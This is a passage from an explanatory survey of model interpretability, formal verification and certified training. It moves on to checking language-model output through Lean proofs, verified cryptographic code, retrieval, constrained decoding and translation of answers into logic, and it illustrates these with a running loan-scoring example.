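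In the experiments, this method ran faster and produced smaller explanations than algorithms that only guarantee that no feature can be dropped. The proofs also avoid an error that can occur when people read additive models in the usual way, by plotting each curve from sampled points. If a curve dips sharply between two of those points, the plot can make a feature look harmless when it could reverse the decision.

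Additive models are often less accurate because they leave out interactions between features. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) studied models that add up terms with several features each. They proved that finding a smallest sufficient reason for these models is as hard as for a general network, even when the number of features per term is capped. They showed that this difficulty can be avoided either by using models whose terms overlap very little or by requiring a stricter kind of sufficient reason, which must hold even if a free feature takes different values in different terms.

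The stricter kind treats the loan network's two units as separate terms. With x2 fixed at 0.9, the first unit's lowest output is 0.4, at x1 = 0, and the most the second subtracts is 0.1, at x1 = 1. No applicant has both values of x1, but even this combination scores 0.3, so the refusal is certain. With x2 = 0.8, the combination scores only 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the stricter test fails, although the true score can't fall below 0.3. The test takes less computation because the verifier can examine each term alone, but it may keep more features than necessary. Across nine benchmarks, the explanations from Refaeli and colleagues were still much smaller than those from the usual algorithms, for models that were more accurate than ordinary additive ones.

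### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Understanding a network can also make it easier to verify. Anyone who knows that the loan network's second unit is off for every real applicant can see, without dividing the problem into cases, that no real applicant gets a negative score.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tried to prove a lower bound on the accuracy of small transformers using mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computation a network's parameters carry out. Each transformer had a single attention-only layer, and its task was to output the largest of K numbers.

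Running the network on every possible input gives its exact accuracy, but this takes about 16.8 million runs for four numbers from 0 to 63, and more than 10¹⁸ for ten. If a researcher discovers that the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output, they can instead examine how much each smaller number could interfere with each larger one. There are only 2,016 such pairs, however many numbers the input contains. Combining the worst cases proves a lower bound on the network's accuracy.

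Gross and colleagues wrote proofs that relied on different amounts of understanding of how a network works. Proofs that used more understanding needed less computation, and the tightness of the bound measured how faithful the explanation was. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents this as a general way to grade explanations of networks and lists two later papers on the method. A program takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation, and returns a guaranteed bound. If the explanation is poor, the bound is weak or the calculation is long, but the guarantee still holds.

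The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". An explanation of a trained network is never perfect, and the small deviations it leaves out follow no pattern that a proof could use. Suppose there are 100 deviations, each of at most 0.01 in either direction. If their signs are random, they usually add up to about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1, which may make the bound useless. The proof can avoid this by examining the deviations individually, but then the explanation no longer makes it shorter. Gross and colleagues suggest accepting guarantees about typical cases instead of the worst case.

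They also couldn't do much to shorten the part of the proof about how attended numbers affect the output, and the proofs gave them no fundamentally new insight into the network. Larger transformers have additional kinds of layers, where more deviations can accumulate.

### Long explanations and impossible inputs

A proved explanation may be too large to read. For the largest digit network, the explanation covered more than half of the picture. De Palma and colleagues respond that readers can focus on the pixels with counterexamples. In one of their pictures, these pixels pointed to a recognisable change from one digit to another. This helps, but 207 pixels are still a lot to interpret.

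Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* that explanations become too broad when they have to rule out every other class. Mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is much more dangerous than mistaking it for a no-passing sign. In their method, ViTaX, the user names the dangerous class, and the method ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the choice between that class and the predicted one. It then finds how many of the top-ranked pixels can change by a set amount while it can still prove that the dangerous class won't win. The resulting explanation is more specific but guarantees less, since the same changes could still make the model classify the stop sign as a no-passing sign.

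Developers can also train a network to have short explanations. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025), the network has a second output that marks features as sufficient to determine its answer. Training penalises the network for marking many features and for changing its answer when the unmarked ones change. Training can search for the most damaging changes to the unmarked features, but a verifier would still have to check that the marked features are sufficient.

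The other objection is that a proof may rely on impossible inputs. VeriX and its successors reduce this problem by allowing only small changes, but the explanation then depends on how large a change is allowed. If x1 and x2 can each change by at most 0.2, the model always refuses the applicant at (0.4, 0.9), so the algorithm frees both features and returns an empty explanation. Wu and colleagues also got an empty explanation for a handwritten 0 when they allowed changes of only 1%. Even a small change can produce an impossible input, such as the change from (0.4, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.4).

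Adding background knowledge is a more direct remedy when somebody can write it as a formula. For images, developers can use a detector of unrealistic inputs, although this can make explanations harder to compute. Bassan, Eliav and Gur instead train the network on such mixed inputs so that its answers to them are less erratic.

Explanations should not always exclude impossible inputs, however. If x1 ≤ x2 always holds, x1 = 0.4 is a sufficient reason for refusal, but the network accepts a faulty record at (0.4, 0.1), which violates this constraint, with a score of −0.3. An applicant needs the explanation that assumes the constraint, but a developer checking how the network handles faulty data needs one that also covers impossible inputs.

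## What each property costs the others

Requiring a model to be interpretable, verifiable or consistent with domain knowledge rules out some models. By a theorem, the best remaining model can be as accurate as the best model overall, but never more accurate. The theorem doesn't determine how much accuracy is lost, if any. It also covers only the best models that exist, and a requirement can improve the model that developers find with limited data. In the digit experiments with 100 labels, for example, adding a correct rule made the trained network much more accurate.

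Any stronger claim about a conflict needs evidence. The claim people make most often is that accurate models have to be hard to understand.

### Accuracy and interpretability

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman, who developed random forests and helped develop CART, wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods". He called this conflict the Occam dilemma, and gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. Many researchers still assume this conflict exists. Guidotti and colleagues, for instance, present it as a trade-off people often face.

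Rudin had already rejected the idea in the paper against explaining black boxes. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, bases a fuller reply on another of Breiman's own observations, that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *CASHomon Sets*, give the formal definition of a Rashomon set. It contains every model f in a chosen family for which

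R(f) ≤ R(f_ref) + ε

Here R is the expected loss, f_ref is a reference model (usually the best one available), and ε is the extra loss the developer will tolerate.

Rudin argues that noisy data make this set large, and that a large set is likely to contain simple models:

1. Noise in the outcomes makes the measured loss vary more from sample to sample.
2. Complex models then do worse on new data, so the developer moves to a simpler family.
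3. In that family, a larger share of the models perform about equally well.
4. Simple functions can approximate more complex ones, so a large enough group of good models includes some that are simpler still.

In the loan example, noise in the outcomes narrows the gap between the models' error rates. The four-leaf tree and the loan network classify 7.1% of applicants differently. Suppose the network's decisions are all correct, so the tree has an error rate of 7.1%. Then suppose that chance events, such as illness, reverse 40% of the outcomes. The network's error rate becomes 40%, and the tree's becomes 0.929 × 0.4 + 0.071 × 0.6 = 41.4%. The difference is now 1.4 percentage points, which is small enough to put the tree in the Rashomon set for ε = 0.02. With a few hundred test applicants, the lender might not be able to tell which model is better.

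Rudin limits the argument to noisy problems, where two people with identical records can have different outcomes. Rudin accepts that very complex networks perform best on problems without this noise, such as recognizing whether a photograph contains a chair.

The argument also requires a simple model family that can approximate the good complex models, even when the labels are noisy. An additive model, for example, gets at most three of the four combinations of a XOR b right. If chance reverses 20% of the labels, its best accuracy is 65%, compared with 80% for a tree with four leaves.

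Breiman may have seen a conflict because he had only weaker simple models to consider. Rudin thinks he probably had linear models and CART trees in mind, since computers of the time could not search for optimal trees.

### Benchmarks on tables of data

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, compared 16 types of model on 51 datasets. One was the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model with a curve for each feature and surfaces for some pairs of features. Its main rivals were boosted trees, which add up many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. These are results after tuning each type and averaging its best versions:

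| Model | Elo rating | Error gap |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1489 | 7.6% |
| EBM (additive) | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | 1201 | 14.9% |
| Linear model | 919 | 30.6% |

Elo is a rating system from chess in which a 400-point lead means an expected 10 wins in 11 comparisons. LightGBM leads EBM by 240 points, so it should win about 80% of their comparisons. The error gap is how much lower the best method's error is than the model's, averaged over the datasets.

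Many of these wins are small. If the best method ranked a borrower who defaults as riskier than one who repays in 90% of pairs, a model with EBM's average gap would do so in 88.3%, and one with LightGBM's gap in 89.1%. EBM also did better than random forests, Breiman's example of an accurate but complex method. The largest drop in the table is between EBM and the linear model, which fits Rudin's explanation of what Breiman saw.

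EBM's score in the table comes from an average of many additive models, so it may be better than the score of a model that someone could read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that even a single EBM can have surfaces too irregular to interpret or compare with expert knowledge. Koike restricts each surface to a simple bell shape. On six benchmarks, the restricted models were about as accurate as standard additive models without pairwise terms, and came close to those with unrestricted pairwise terms.

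Complex models have improved since 2025. A tabular foundation model is a large network, trained in advance on many tables, that takes a new dataset as input and makes predictions without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the 220-million-parameter model of that name has an Elo rating of 1866 on the same 51 datasets, against 1404 for LightGBM, so it should beat LightGBM in about 93% of comparisons. The 2025 and 2026 ratings aren't comparable, because the set of competitors has changed. LightGBM's error gap has grown from 8.3% to 16.4%, mainly because the best methods are now better. Prior Labs' results don't include an additive model, but EBM's gap has presumably grown too.

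Complex neural networks now show gains on some tabular benchmarks, modest in absolute terms, although Rudin wrote in 2025 that they "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average score of 0.854 for a TabPFN model and 0.828 for XGBoost on 49 classification datasets. *Light-Weight Benchmarks Reveal the Hidden Hardware Cost of Zero-Shot Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between earlier foundation models and boosted trees, but it tested only four datasets, too few to detect a gap of this size. Prior Labs found that well-tuned ordinary neural networks still do best on very large tables and when the test data come from a new group or a later period, as when a lender scores next year's applicants.

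Choosing a readable model can also increase computing time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that methods that search for small models take significantly longer to train. EBM and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, consistently predicted numbers well. For yes-or-no outcomes, the ranking of methods varied by dataset, so developers should try several.

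On tabular data, experiments have measured a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and it is usually small for good additive models. An accurate model does not have to be complex, though people habitually assume it does.

The Rashomon effect makes it harder to learn about the world from a readable model. Ewald and colleagues searched for near-best models of several types and found that a feature's importance can vary substantially between types. A lender who picks one of many equally good models learns what that model relies on, but another good model might rely on something else.

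### Accuracy and verifiability

Verifiers often fail on networks that developers trained only for accuracy. Certified training aims to produce networks on which a verifier will succeed.

Suppose the lender's records include a borrower at (0.5, 0.5) who defaulted, so the right score is 1. The lender wants the score to stay close to 1 when x1 and x2 each change by up to 0.1, even if some of the resulting inputs are impossible. Ideally, training would minimize the highest loss over all these inputs. Calculating that loss exactly is as hard as verification, so developers approximate it in two ways.

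An attack searches for a bad input, usually by following the gradient. It may miss the worst one, so the loss it finds can be lower than the worst-case loss but never higher. Bound propagation computes a lower bound on the network's score, which gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. With intervals, the first unit outputs at least 0.3 and the second at most 0.2, so the score is at least 0.1.

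| Score used in training | Value | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the record itself | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Lowest score an attack finds | 0.3 | 0.49 |
| Interval bound | 0.1 | 0.81 |

Training on attacked inputs alone produces fairly accurate networks that resist attacks, but verifiers can prove very little about them. Training on interval bounds alone produces networks that are easier to verify but much less accurate. The most successful recent methods mix the two, for example with the loss

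(1 − α) × attacked loss + α × bound loss

For this borrower, α = 0.1 gives 0.9 × 0.49 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.522.

The bound loss changes the network in ways that make proofs easier. The lowest true score is 0.3, reached at inputs such as (0.4, 0.4). The second unit outputs zero there, so training on this input after an attack finds it would not change that unit's weight in the final sum. But halving the weight would raise the interval bound from 0.1 to 0.2, so training with the bound loss tends to shrink it. In a larger network, changes like this can weaken units that accuracy depends on.

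Two training methods from 2026 are meant to recover some of that accuracy. Both train a teacher network on attacked inputs, then train a student of the same design with a mixed loss and reward it for imitating the teacher. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) presents CC-Dist, in which the student imitates the values in the teacher's last hidden layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, in which the student imitates the teacher's output probabilities.

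CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet contains slightly larger ones in 200 classes. The table gives standard accuracy, measured on unaltered photographs, followed by certified accuracy. The column headings show how much each colour value may change.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds only | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
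| Mixed loss, no teacher | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |
| CC-Dist (average of six runs) | 81.59% / 64.43% | 55.18% / 35.05% | 43.86% / 27.61% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

CC-Dist has higher standard accuracy than AD-CERT but lower certified accuracy, by less than a point in every column. Using only interval bounds gives the lowest standard accuracy in every column. It also gives the lowest certified accuracy, except on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where all four methods are within a point of one another. Melis and colleagues also varied α on TinyImageNet. As they lowered it, standard accuracy rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply once α became too small. Putting too much weight on proofs can therefore lower certified accuracy as well as standard accuracy.

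Accuracy falls on harder tasks. On 64-by-64-pixel photographs from the much larger ImageNet collection, CC-Dist reached 28.62% standard accuracy and 14.12% certified accuracy.

#### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Linear bounds are usually tighter than intervals, but networks trained on them have consistently done worse. Melis and colleagues cite two explanations.

Tighter bounds can jump during training. A common rule for linear bounds bounds a ReLU unit from below with a line of slope 1 if the unit's input range extends further above zero than below it, and slope 0 otherwise. If a training step moves the range from [−1.01, 1] to [−1, 1.01], the lowest point of the line jumps from 0 to −1, while the interval bound stays at 0. Gradient descent works poorly when small changes to the weights cause jumps in the loss.

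The other explanation is that training on intervals changes the network until its interval bounds are nearly exact. Halving the second unit's weight did this on a small scale by bringing the bound closer to the true minimum of 0.3. Training on other bounds has less of this effect.

Developers can also use tighter bounds after training. De Palma trained networks with intervals and then verified them with linear bounds and branch and bound, as did Melis and colleagues. Intervals may not remain the best choice for training. De Palma cites evidence that networks trained with tighter bounds can represent more, and researchers are working on the problem of jumps.

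#### How much of the conflict is unavoidable

Part of this conflict is provably unavoidable. If two applicants need different decisions, but allowed changes can turn both into the same input, no model can be correct and robust for both. Such overlap is probably rare for photographs of different objects when the changes are as small as 2/255. Most of the lost accuracy in the table is therefore an empirical finding that depends on the training method. On TinyImageNet, standard accuracy rose from 26.77% with intervals alone to 43.86% with CC-Dist, and certified accuracy also rose.

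### Interpretability and verifiability

Interpretability does not guarantee verifiability, or vice versa. People may expect the two to come together because small models, such as the four-leaf loan tree, tend to be easier both to read and to verify.

A model can be verified even if people can't read it. Nobody can read the seven-layer networks trained with AD-CERT, but a verifier proved that the best one for CIFAR-10 keeps the right answer on 65.08% of test photographs. VGGNet-16 is also unreadable, yet the leading verifier in the competition run by Ladner and colleagues proved or disproved every specification for it. The irregular surfaces in Koike's criticism of EBM can also be checked by a program. If a surface is stored as a grid of 100 by 100 values, the program needs 9,900 comparisons to check whether it ever falls as one feature rises, while a person looking at the plot could easily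 miss a small dip.

A readable model can also be impossible to verify. Anyone can understand the rule "if there is an obstacle within 5 metres, brake". But proving that a car with this rule never hits anything requires a model of the brakes, the road surface and everyone who might step into the road. If the car relies on a camera, the proof also requires a definition of obstacles in pixels.

No theorem puts these two properties in conflict, and the examples here don't suggest a general pattern. But a developer who treats them as one property may skip a test that the model would fail.

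### Domain knowledge and scale

Handwritten rules are said to scale poorly, which is partly true. Any two rules can interact, and the 243 rules for the driving videos form 29,403 pairs. Under standard assumptions, reasoning with a set of rules is provably intractable in the worst case.

Data also cost money, so the choice between writing a rule and buying labels depends on their prices. In the digit experiments, one rule replaced at least 900 labels. Suppose an expert charges $800 to write and test a rule that saves 900 labels. If each label costs 10 cents, the developer should buy the labels for $90. If a doctor must examine an X-ray for each label at $5, the labels cost $4,500 and the rule is cheaper. A rule becomes less valuable as the developer collects more labels.

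Either expert rules or learned models can be easier to keep up to date, depending on what changes. If the lender starts offering ten-year loans, an expert can adjust the rules at once, whereas complete records of how those loans turn out will take ten years. But if borrowers' habits change gradually, new records will reflect this even if no expert notices. More data also can't replace a rule that must always hold, as the diabetes predictions from UK Biobank showed.

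An interpretable model can match the accuracy of more complex ones and also let experts contribute their knowledge. Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using dispatchers' notes and electrical records that went back to the 1880s. Boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Because the power engineers could understand the logistic regression, their comments helped Rudin's team correct the data and refine the problem, which improved accuracy. The engineers did not have to write a complete set of rules to contribute what they knew.

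TabPFN-3.5 uses knowledge on a much larger scale. Its developers trained it on artificial tables and adjusted the program that generates them to produce more of the kinds found in practice, such as tables with many columns or grouped rows. This gives the model general knowledge about tables, but not the specific fact that x1 cannot exceed x2.

### A procedure for conflicting requirements

General patterns can't tell a developer what a requirement will cost in a particular project. The developer can measure it:

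1. Write each requirement as a test that a model passes or fails, and mark those that nobody is allowed to trade, such as legal duties and safety limits.
2. Find the most accurate model that passes every test, trying several types of model.
3. Remove one requirement, search again with the same data and effort, and record how much accuracy improves. Put the requirement back and repeat this for each of the others.
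4. Where the price is high, look for a cheaper way to meet the requirement. Drop it only if it is one that people may trade.

The developer should also measure how much the mandatory requirements reduce performance, because a large loss is a reason to look for a better method. Each search needs several runs, since a difference of half a point may be due to chance. Removing requirements one at a time can miss a loss that two of them share. If the lender wants a tree with at most four leaves and a model that fits on an index card, removing either requirement alone may change nothing. The developer should therefore try removing related requirements together.

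Suppose a company is building a camera that sorts objects into ten classes, and CIFAR-10 is a fair substitute for its photographs. The company believes that noise can change each colour value by up to 8/255. It wants a network for which a verifier can prove, on as many test photographs as possible, that noise won't change the right answer. Its verifier handles only ReLU networks. Melis and colleagues' results give the price of each requirement:

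| Requirement relaxed | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| Allow networks without ReLU | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| Train against noise, but require no proofs | 73.55% | about 0% |
| Cover changes of only 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% (for the smaller changes) |

The restriction to ReLU networks is the easiest to give up, because it serves only the company's current software. SortNet, the alternative in the table, is a network whose design limits how fast its output can change. It is better on both measures here, but at 2/255 it reaches only 67.72% and 56.94%, well below the ReLU network. How much one requirement reduces performance can therefore depend on the others.

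Requiring proofs lowers standard accuracy by almost 20 points, and De Palma's comparable networks differ by 23 points. But the company learns much more about how the network responds to noise. When Melis and colleagues attacked the network trained for proofs, it kept the right answer on 36.69% of photographs. They proved robustness for 35.84%, so the true share of robust photographs lies between those figures. The network trained without proofs kept the right answer on 41.99%, but a stronger attack might lower that figure by any amount. Melis and colleagues tried to prove its robustness on ten photographs, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and succeeded on none. De Palma tried 500 with a similar network and also succeeded on none.

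The proofs cover only the test photographs and small changes to them. For new photographs, 35.84% is an estimate, and the company can't run the verifier for every object on a conveyor belt if each run may take minutes.

The size of the noise matters most, so the company should measure it before training anything else. If the noise never exceeds 2/255, the company can have a standard accuracy of 79.21% with proofs or 88.67% without them, and has to decide whether the proofs justify losing 9.46 percentage points of accuracy. If the noise reaches 8/255, a camera that sorts barely half of all objects correctly is probably useless, even with proofs for a third of all objects. In that case, the company would do better to buy a less noisy sensor or improve the lighting than to keep adjusting the network.

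## Language models and other very large systems

Unlike the company with the sorting camera, most users of a language model can't write their requirement as a formula. A language model is a large neural network, usually a transformer, that continues a text. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same model may answer a legal question and then write a computer program.

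Proving that a whole large language model meets a requirement is infeasible for nearly all useful requirements. Bound propagation is already difficult for transformers with fewer than 100,000 parameters, and large language models have billions. Testing every prompt is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens. Even a much faster verifier would still need a formal specification, and nobody has one for "gives sound medical advice" or "never helps a fraudster". Developers therefore check or control the finished answer, the documents the model reads, the tokens it may choose, or parts of its internal computation.

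### Checking the answer instead of the model

A proof written for Lean is easy to check, even if it was hard to find. Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, rejects a proof if any step fails, whether a mathematician or a language model wrote it.

Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of Valiant's conjecture, also known as VP ≠ VNP, on 23 November 2026. The proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent of a matrix in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the matrix. For a two-by-two matrix, the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc. For a 13-by-13 matrix, each has more than six billion terms, but shortcuts make the determinant quick to calculate. Anthropic's paper runs to 70 pages, according to NDTV. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports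 that both companies also published Lean versions of their proofs and that Anthropic's passed three independently written checkers.

These checks establish that the encoded theorem follows from Lean's axioms, but they guarantee nothing about the model's next output. A model that fails 99 times and succeeds once still produces a proved theorem, because its developers can discard the failures.

People still have to confirm that the encoded theorem is the one they meant, but this can take little reading. In August 2026 a team at Anthropic had Claude write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that the work took 11 days and produced proofs of 30,300 theorems. People wrote only the one-line statement of the goal. Claude's agents wrote the intermediate statements, but a badly chosen one can't make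 the final theorem false, because Lean would reject any step that didn't follow from it. A reader therefore needs to understand only the goal and the definitions it uses.

For Fermat's theorem, those definitions are little more than whole numbers, addition and powers. Valiant's conjecture also needs definitions of a circuit, its size and polynomial growth, any of which could contain a mistake. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release that makes checking easier by listing its twelve main statements with their locations and axioms, so readers don't have to search 249 pages for them.

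The loan network shows how a statement can go wrong. Suppose an engineer writes the two shares as whole percentages and wants to prove that the score is never negative:

```
def score (x1 x2 : Nat) : Nat :=
  (x1 + x2 - 50) - (x1 - x2)

theorem never_negative (x1 x2 : Nat) :
    0 ≤ score x1 x2 := Nat.zero_le _
```

Lean accepts this. `Nat` means the whole numbers from zero up, and subtraction on them stops at zero, so 30 − 50 gives 0. This is wrong for the subtraction between the brackets, but the definition looks right because stopping at zero has the same effect as ReLU inside each pair. At (90, 10) the formula gives 50 − 80 = 0, while the real network outputs −0.3, so the engineer's proof is valid but is about a different network.

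The tests recommended for a verifier's specifications, such as running one known input, would also catch this mistake. They matter more now that few people write Lean themselves. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) argues that nobody needs to write Lean by hand any more because AI can generate it. A reader commented that people who don't know Lean don't know what they have formalised.

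#### Errors in the proof checker

The kernel is also a program, so it can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. The disproof exploited a bug in the kernel. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false" three days later, and the developers released a fix within an hour of that report.

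Running a second checker helps, but not always. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports that a separate checker, nanoda, did not have this bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both bugs. People who may receive deliberately misleading proofs therefore need up-to-date copies of several checkers. In *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug a wager*, one researcher bets that within a year a false proof will get past both AI and human reviewers.

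#### Correct proofs that nobody understands

In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, some with Lean certificates. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026) says in *Podcast about the Topic* that almost nobody understood any of the proofs at first. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, spent weeks studying the proof with colleagues and an AI model before giving talks on it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that another OpenAI proof is correct because of Lean, but complains that the written version buries the main idea deep in the paper.

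Mathematicians can trust these theorems before they understand why they are true, but they still need the explanation to adapt an idea to another problem.

### Verified program code

Code suits output checking because a programming language defines exactly what each instruction does. A language model can write a program together with a proof that it meets a specification, and the developer can reject any program whose proof fails. *can we secure ai with formal methods november december 2025* describes a benchmark of 12,504 specifications for this task in Lean, Dafny and Verus (a verifier for Rust).

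Most results so far concern code that people had already written. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes the usual steps. Engineers turn a published standard into a formal specification, and a translation tool turns the Rust code into a model in Lean. People and AI agents then prove that the model matches the specification. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that agents wrote about 5,100 theorems and 125,000 lines of proof for this project, at a cost of a few dollars per line of Rust.

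AI can also write the specifications of a program's internal functions. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) presents CryptoProver, which starts from a description of what a library's public functions must do. Without changing the code, it produced a new proof for Curve25519-dalek, a library that had taken three people five months to verify. If the AI writes an internal specification that is too weak, the proof about the public functions fails, so nobody gets a false guarantee. There is no comparable protection against a mistake in the description of the public functions.

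The largest example is Signal, whose encryption WhatsApp and Google Messages also use. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof Code system had verified the library containing this encryption in four weeks. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that people and models wrote the specifications together and that experts reviewed every one. Agents then wrote the proofs and marked about 1% of the codebase for people to examine. The parts rest on different kinds of evidence:

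| Part | Size | Basis for trusting it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications and description of the machine | about 26,000 lines | People's judgement |
| Reasoning about the protocol | 1.2 million lines | Lean |
| Match between the program and its specification | 5.3 million lines | Lean |
| Low-level cryptographic components | | Assumption |

The Google DeepMind team that worked on the proof of Signal's encryption protocol verified the compiled program, which is what a device runs. People therefore don't have to trust the compiler, though they do have to trust the description of how the processor behaves. Lean checks 250 lines for every line that has to be trusted. The line counts for the proofs come from Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, and Libnanews' *Signal* describes the trusted parts.

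The researchers also put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system proved each altered version insecure. This is good evidence that the specifications were strong enough to exclude those two bugs, though they could still miss a kind of attack that nobody thought of. The proofs don't cover the rest of the Signal app, such as its screens and contact list.

Twenty-six thousand lines is a lot to read carefully. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human work in verifying a cryptographic protocol went into statements and definitions, which needed dozens of rounds of review. This work was still much easier than checking every argument in the original paper. Reviewers worked faster with a document that showed each Lean statement beside its meaning in English.

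Swarat Chaudhuri of Google DeepMind argues against having AI write both the goals and the proofs. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* reports that he compared this to an exam written by the person taking it.

### Supplying facts and enforcing rules

A language model learns many facts in training, but nobody can list them all or reliably correct a single one. They also don't include the lender's current policy. Retrieval supplies missing knowledge like this when someone asks a question. A typical system splits documents into passages and uses a neural network to turn each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same with the question, then copies the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's into the prompt.

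This can fail before the model writes anything. Suppose one passage of the lender's policy requires staff to refuse anyone who missed more than 30% of payments, and the next makes an exception if all the missed payments fell within a single month. If the system finds only the first passage, the model may give a wrong answer and cite a real page to support it. A knowledge graph can store an explicit link between the rule and its exception for a program to follow. But someone has to create that link, and a language model that builds the graph automatically may leave it out.

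The model can also misread a passage or ignore it. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested commercial legal research tools that use retrieval. The tools gave false answers, or cited sources that didn't support them, on 17% to 33% of questions. GPT-4 without retrieval did so on 43%. Those products and models are now old, but the comparison shows that access to the right documents reduces errors but doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

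Developers can strictly enforce rules about the form of a language model's output. Before the model chooses each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted text, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities. In 2024 OpenAI reported that training alone made a model follow complicated data formats in 93% of tests, and that adding this method raised the figure to 100%.

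Filtering one token at a time can distort the answer, however. Suppose a model writes "refuse" with probability 0.6 and "accept" with probability 0.4. After "refuse", it gives the applicant's age as the reason 90% of the time and missed payments 10% of the time. A rule forbids age as a reason. Here are the results of two ways to enforce it:

| Method | Refuse | Accept |
|---|---|---|
| Filter each token | 60% | 40% |
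| Remove forbidden letters and rescale the rest | 13% | 87% |

The filter allows "refuse" because a permitted reason can follow it, and then leaves missed payments as the only choice. Every letter follows the rule, but most refusals now give a reason the model would rarely have produced. The other method rescales the probabilities of whole letters, like the layer that gives forbidden combinations zero probability. The probability of a refusal is then 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.4), or about 13%. This method is exact here, but adding up the probabilities of all permitted texts is impractical for long answers. Neither method proves that the applicant's age had no effect on the model's decision.

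### Translating an answer into logic

Another option is to let the model write freely and compare the draft with a written policy. This takes three steps:

1. Turn the policy into logical rules once, and have an expert review them.
2. Translate each question and draft answer into the variables those rules use.
3. Ask a solver whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them or depends on missing information.

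For example, a chatbot tells a customer, "You missed 40% of your payments, so the lender will refuse you." The translation is "missed = 40%" and "decision = refuse". The solver reports that the conclusion doesn't follow, because all the missed payments might have fallen within a single month. The chatbot can then ask the customer whether they did.

The solver's reasoning is exact, so most of the risk is in the translation. If the customer is "behind on" 40% of payments, a translator may record those payments as missed when they were only late. The solver will then check the wrong claim. This resembles a reasoning shortcut because the solver applies a correct rule to the wrong concept.

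*Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu et al., 2022) found that a language model translated only 25.3% of competition mathematics problems perfectly into formal language. Policy questions use simpler logic, and methods have improved. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless et al., 2025) describes an Amazon system that translates each answer several times and checks whether the translations are equivalent. In tests, its soundness exceeded 99%, meaning it almost never approved an answer that didn't follow from the policy.

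Repeated translation works best when the mistakes are independent. If a translator is wrong 5% of the time, two independent attempts will both be wrong only 0.25% of the time. But two copies of the same model may well make the same mistake with "behind on". Developers should therefore measure errors on their own customers' questions, including ambiguous ones. They should also count how many correct answers the system rejects, because a checker that rejected everything would never approve a wrong answer.

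### Tracing features inside large models

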